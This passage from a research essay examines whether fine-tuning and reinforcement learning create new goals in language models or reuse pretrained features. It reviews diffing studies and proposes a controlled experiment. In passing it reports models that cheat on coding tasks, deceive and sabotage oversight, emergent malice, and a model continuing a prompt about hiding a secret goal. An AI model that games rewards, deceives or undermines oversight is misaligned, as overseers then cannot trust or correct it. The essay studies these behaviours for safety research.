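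To support the conclusion, Step 3 therefore needs the stronger claim that a goal consists of a particular set of active features, so that knowing the features means knowing the goal. The steering evidence counts against this claim, because the same direction triggered backtracking in a reasoning model but not in its base model.

### "Did not" and "cannot"

Steps 1 to 3 describe what fine-tuning has done so far, and step 4 describes what it can do. The difference is clearest in reinforcement learning experiments, where a model learns only from answers it happens to produce.

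Clay and colleagues chose one problem from the AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students, and one model, the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B. They trained a second copy on the correct answer to make it more likely to solve the problem, and trained a third copy away from that answer to make it less likely. Then they applied reinforcement learning with one of two rewards. The model received the sparse reward only for a correct final answer, while the dense reward also gave credit for each of five intermediate results.

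| Starting model | Correct before | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained towards the answer | 27% | 86% | 87% |
| Unmodified | 4% | 10% | 92% |
| Trained away from the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The results with the dense reward show that the obstacle was search, because correct solutions were too rare for the model to learn much from them. With only the sparse reward, the failure could have been mistaken for a sign that the unmodified model lacked something it needed. Clay and colleagues also report that the model combined partial steps into valid solutions that differed from their reference solution.

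A second task, in which models had to produce a particular film quotation word for word, had the same pattern. Under the sparse reward, a model that already produced the quotation 3.5% of the time reached 99.9%. One that produced it 0.5% of the time reached 10%, or nearly 50% with a reward for coming close. A model that never produced it in 10,000 attempts did not learn it from the sparse reward.

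This is good evidence that a model that fails to learn a task under sparse rewards may still be able to represent the solution. It is weaker evidence about whether fine-tuning creates new features, because Clay and colleagues did not compare the models' activations, and a quotation or a proof can consist entirely of familiar steps in an unfamiliar order. The dense reward also contained a lot of information about the solution, which developers would rarely have for a goal they did not intend to teach.

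Du and colleagues found less evidence of new abilities. They took 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right after it. The original model solved all of them at least once in 64 attempts. In another experiment, adding worked examples to the prompt raised the original model's accuracy on school problems from 40% to 75%, nearly all of the gain from training, which brought it to 76%. On a harder set of problems, the prompt recovered only about a third of the gain (36% to 45%, compared with 61% after training). The rest could come from existing skills that the prompt failed to bring out, or from something that training added.

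Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining text, but another in which small pretrained models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. They also note that networks with no pretraining have reached superhuman play at chess and Go through reinforcement learning. These networks had no human characters to reuse, so their ability to pursue a win must have come entirely from the training. In principle, the same training signal could build something new in a pretrained network, but this doesn't establish whether it does so when an easier route exists.

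### The fine-tunes that researchers have compared

Most model diffing has covered open models of up to about 30 billion parameters after chat tuning, narrow supervised training or imitation of a larger model's solutions. All three favour reuse of existing features. Chat tuning mostly teaches conduct that human text already describes, narrow supervised training is short, and imitation teaches a model the habits of another, many of which came from similar text. Finding reuse in these cases is therefore weak evidence about training that doesn't favour it.

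Long reinforcement learning is the most important gap. Lindsey and colleagues, who expect the best diffing method to depend on fine-tuning's share of the total computation, also note that many arguments about dangerous AI concern reinforcement learning in particular. The recent studies of reinforcement learning used little of it:

| Study | Model | Amount of reinforcement learning | What it found |
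|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B | 100–300 steps | Change no larger than the difference between reruns |
| Shi and colleagues | Three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters | One pass through 47,000 problems | Few model-specific latents |
| Du and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B, chat version | 600 steps | Large shifts in about ten latents, mostly for formatting |

Du and colleagues fitted one SAE to activations from the original model and all its later checkpoints, so a new direction could in principle have received its own latent. But the SAE left 52% of the variance unexplained at the start of training and 54% at the end, and a new direction could easily be in the unexplained half. They also trained the SAE on activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model began to reason.

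In Du and colleagues' experiment, the first 600 training steps mainly taught the model to put its answers in the required format. Steering the original model with the latents that had become more active raised the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted from 5% to 19%, close to the trained model's 18%. After another 2,000 steps, accuracy, counted regardless of format, rose from 30% to 41%, which they describe as a modest but real gain in reasoning. They restarted the learning rate for this run, so the earlier plateau reflected their training schedule and not a limit on what the model could learn.

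The crosscoder studies included one model that was trained more heavily, NVIDIA's 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The corrected crosscoder showed no new latents in it, which is the best single piece of evidence that long reinforcement learning reuses existing features, but that kind of crosscoder tends to miss rare changes.

Frontier developers do much more of this training and publish only fragments of their comparisons. Marks and colleagues write that fine-tuning grew substantially during 2025, but they did not notice their account describing model behavior less well. They suggest that goals unrelated to any persona could arise from training on tasks far from human text, such as working with industrial sensors or genomic data, or directly operating hundreds of factories.

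### What a single score can call up

The best evidence for the claim is how much fine-tuned models produce that their training data never specified. Wang and colleagues, for example, produced broad malice by training with only a score. Marks and colleagues describe a case without malice, in which a model trained to use archaic bird names also gave the number of US states as 38, as if it were the nineteenth century, though it had not been trained on the number of states.

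When Anthropic researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about hiding its secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that training had rewarded an interest in paperclips. The model had already learned to associate secretive AIs with this goal during pretraining.

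Reinforcement learning with a sparse reward gives these old patterns a further advantage. A villain persona that the model already plays once in a hundred attempts will earn rewards from the start, while a goal it never acts on will earn none.

One commenter on the essay by Marks and colleagues objects that the account explains results only after they are known. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so if emergent misalignment had not occurred, a defender could have said that the model had adopted the character of a careless programmer. Marks and colleagues answer that the training examples insert flaws for no apparent reason, which suggests malice more than carelessness, and that the opposite result would be even harder to explain for the bird names. The commenter concedes the point about the bird names but still wants predictions made in advance. That is fair, because "the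 nearest character in the pretraining data" has no agreed definition, so two people could use it to make different predictions.

Training on a score also activates an existing persona only when one fits the rewarded behavior, as one clearly does for bad advice. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment in models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, but they did find more deception and more sabotage of oversight. These behaviors may come from a different set of existing features, or from a narrower strategy that the training itself shaped. Auditors looking for a villainous persona would miss such a strategy.

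The commenter insisted that the process in *AI 2027* is "the same Assistant stuff the whole way through", but gradual change could still leave something descended from the assistant that no longer resembles any pretrained character. Suppose each round of training turns a feature's direction by 10 degrees. Its cosine with the previous version is 0.98, so a test would treat the two as the same feature. After nine rounds in the same plane, the direction is perpendicular to the pretrained one, even though each round reused the feature from the round before.

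### How the three versions fare

| Version of the claim | Judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: fine-tuning mostly reuses features and sometimes adds some | Well supported for chat tuning and short training, open for long reinforcement learning | Several methods agree, but they share a bias towards old and interpretable features |
| Intermediate: fine-tuning favours goals near existing features | Plausible, with no direct test in language models | Theory for simple networks and the experiments on rewards both point this way, but neither compares goals of equal difficulty |
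| Strong: fine-tuning can reach only goals built from old features | Unsupported, and false for neural networks in general | A two-layer network can provably learn a missing feature, and with no limit on combinations the claim excludes nothing |

The intermediate version, that fine-tuning tends to produce familiar goals but isn't limited to them, matters most for safety. If it is right, enough training pressure could overcome that tendency, and developers would want to know how much.

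### An experiment to separate a preference from a limit

An unfamiliar goal might take longer to learn than a familiar one for reasons unrelated to pretraining, so comparing the two would not settle the matter. Researchers could avoid this problem by pretraining two small models on the same text, except that model A's text would include thousands of documents about an invented concept, X, and model B's would include as many about another invented concept, Y. They would then train copies of both models towards a goal that depends on X and towards one that depends on Y.

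Each goal would be familiar to one model and unfamiliar to the other. If Y is harder to learn than X, that affects both sides of the comparison equally and cancels out. X and Y should not have short definitions in everyday terms, or a model could assemble them from other concepts. Before fine-tuning, the researchers would check that a simple classifier cannot detect Y in model A's activations or X in model B's.

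Training should use worked examples, a sparse reward and a dense reward, since a model that never stumbles on the right behaviour fails under a sparse reward whatever it can represent. The results would then distinguish several possibilities:

| Result for the unfamiliar goal | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| As quick to learn as the familiar one, with no new direction | Old features combine easily, and the concept was not really missing |
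| Slower to learn but equally good in the end, with a new direction | A preference that training can overcome |
| Fails under the sparse reward, succeeds otherwise | A limit on search, not on representation |
| Fails under every kind of training, even with far more of it | Evidence for a real limit |

A further condition would directly measure the preference for the familiar concept. The training data would fit two goals, one based on the familiar concept and one on the unfamiliar concept, which agree on 95% of the examples. Testing the model in new situations where the goals disagree would show which one it had learned. Raising the share of training examples where they disagree would then show how much evidence it takes to move the model away from the familiar goal.

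To look for new directions, the researchers should use several methods that miss different things. A BatchTopK crosscoder with Latent Scaling gives a conservative count. The Delta-Crosscoder of Kassem and colleagues is better suited to small changes, and transcoder adapters can reveal new computation over old directions. Steering the original model with each candidate direction would test whether its later layers already respond to it. The researchers should also test each method on a model in which they have planted a feature. If the method finds that feature, its failure to find any in another model is some evidence that there are none.

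The proof by Chen and colleagues suggests how many runs this needs. If researchers compare each fine-tuned model only with its base model, they need 19 runs before the p-value can fall to 0.05. Comparing the familiar and unfamiliar conditions with each other is cheaper. With four runs of each, the chance that two equivalent kinds of training would give completely separate ranges of change is at most

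$$\frac{2\cdot 4!\cdot 4!}{8!}\approx 0.029$$

Small models would also make it practical to vary the amount of fine-tuning, the variable Lindsey and colleagues single out, from 1% of the pretraining computation to 100% or more. The design's main weakness is that a small model has fewer concepts to combine into a substitute for the missing one. Repeating the experiment at several sizes would show whether the preference for familiar goals grows with model size.
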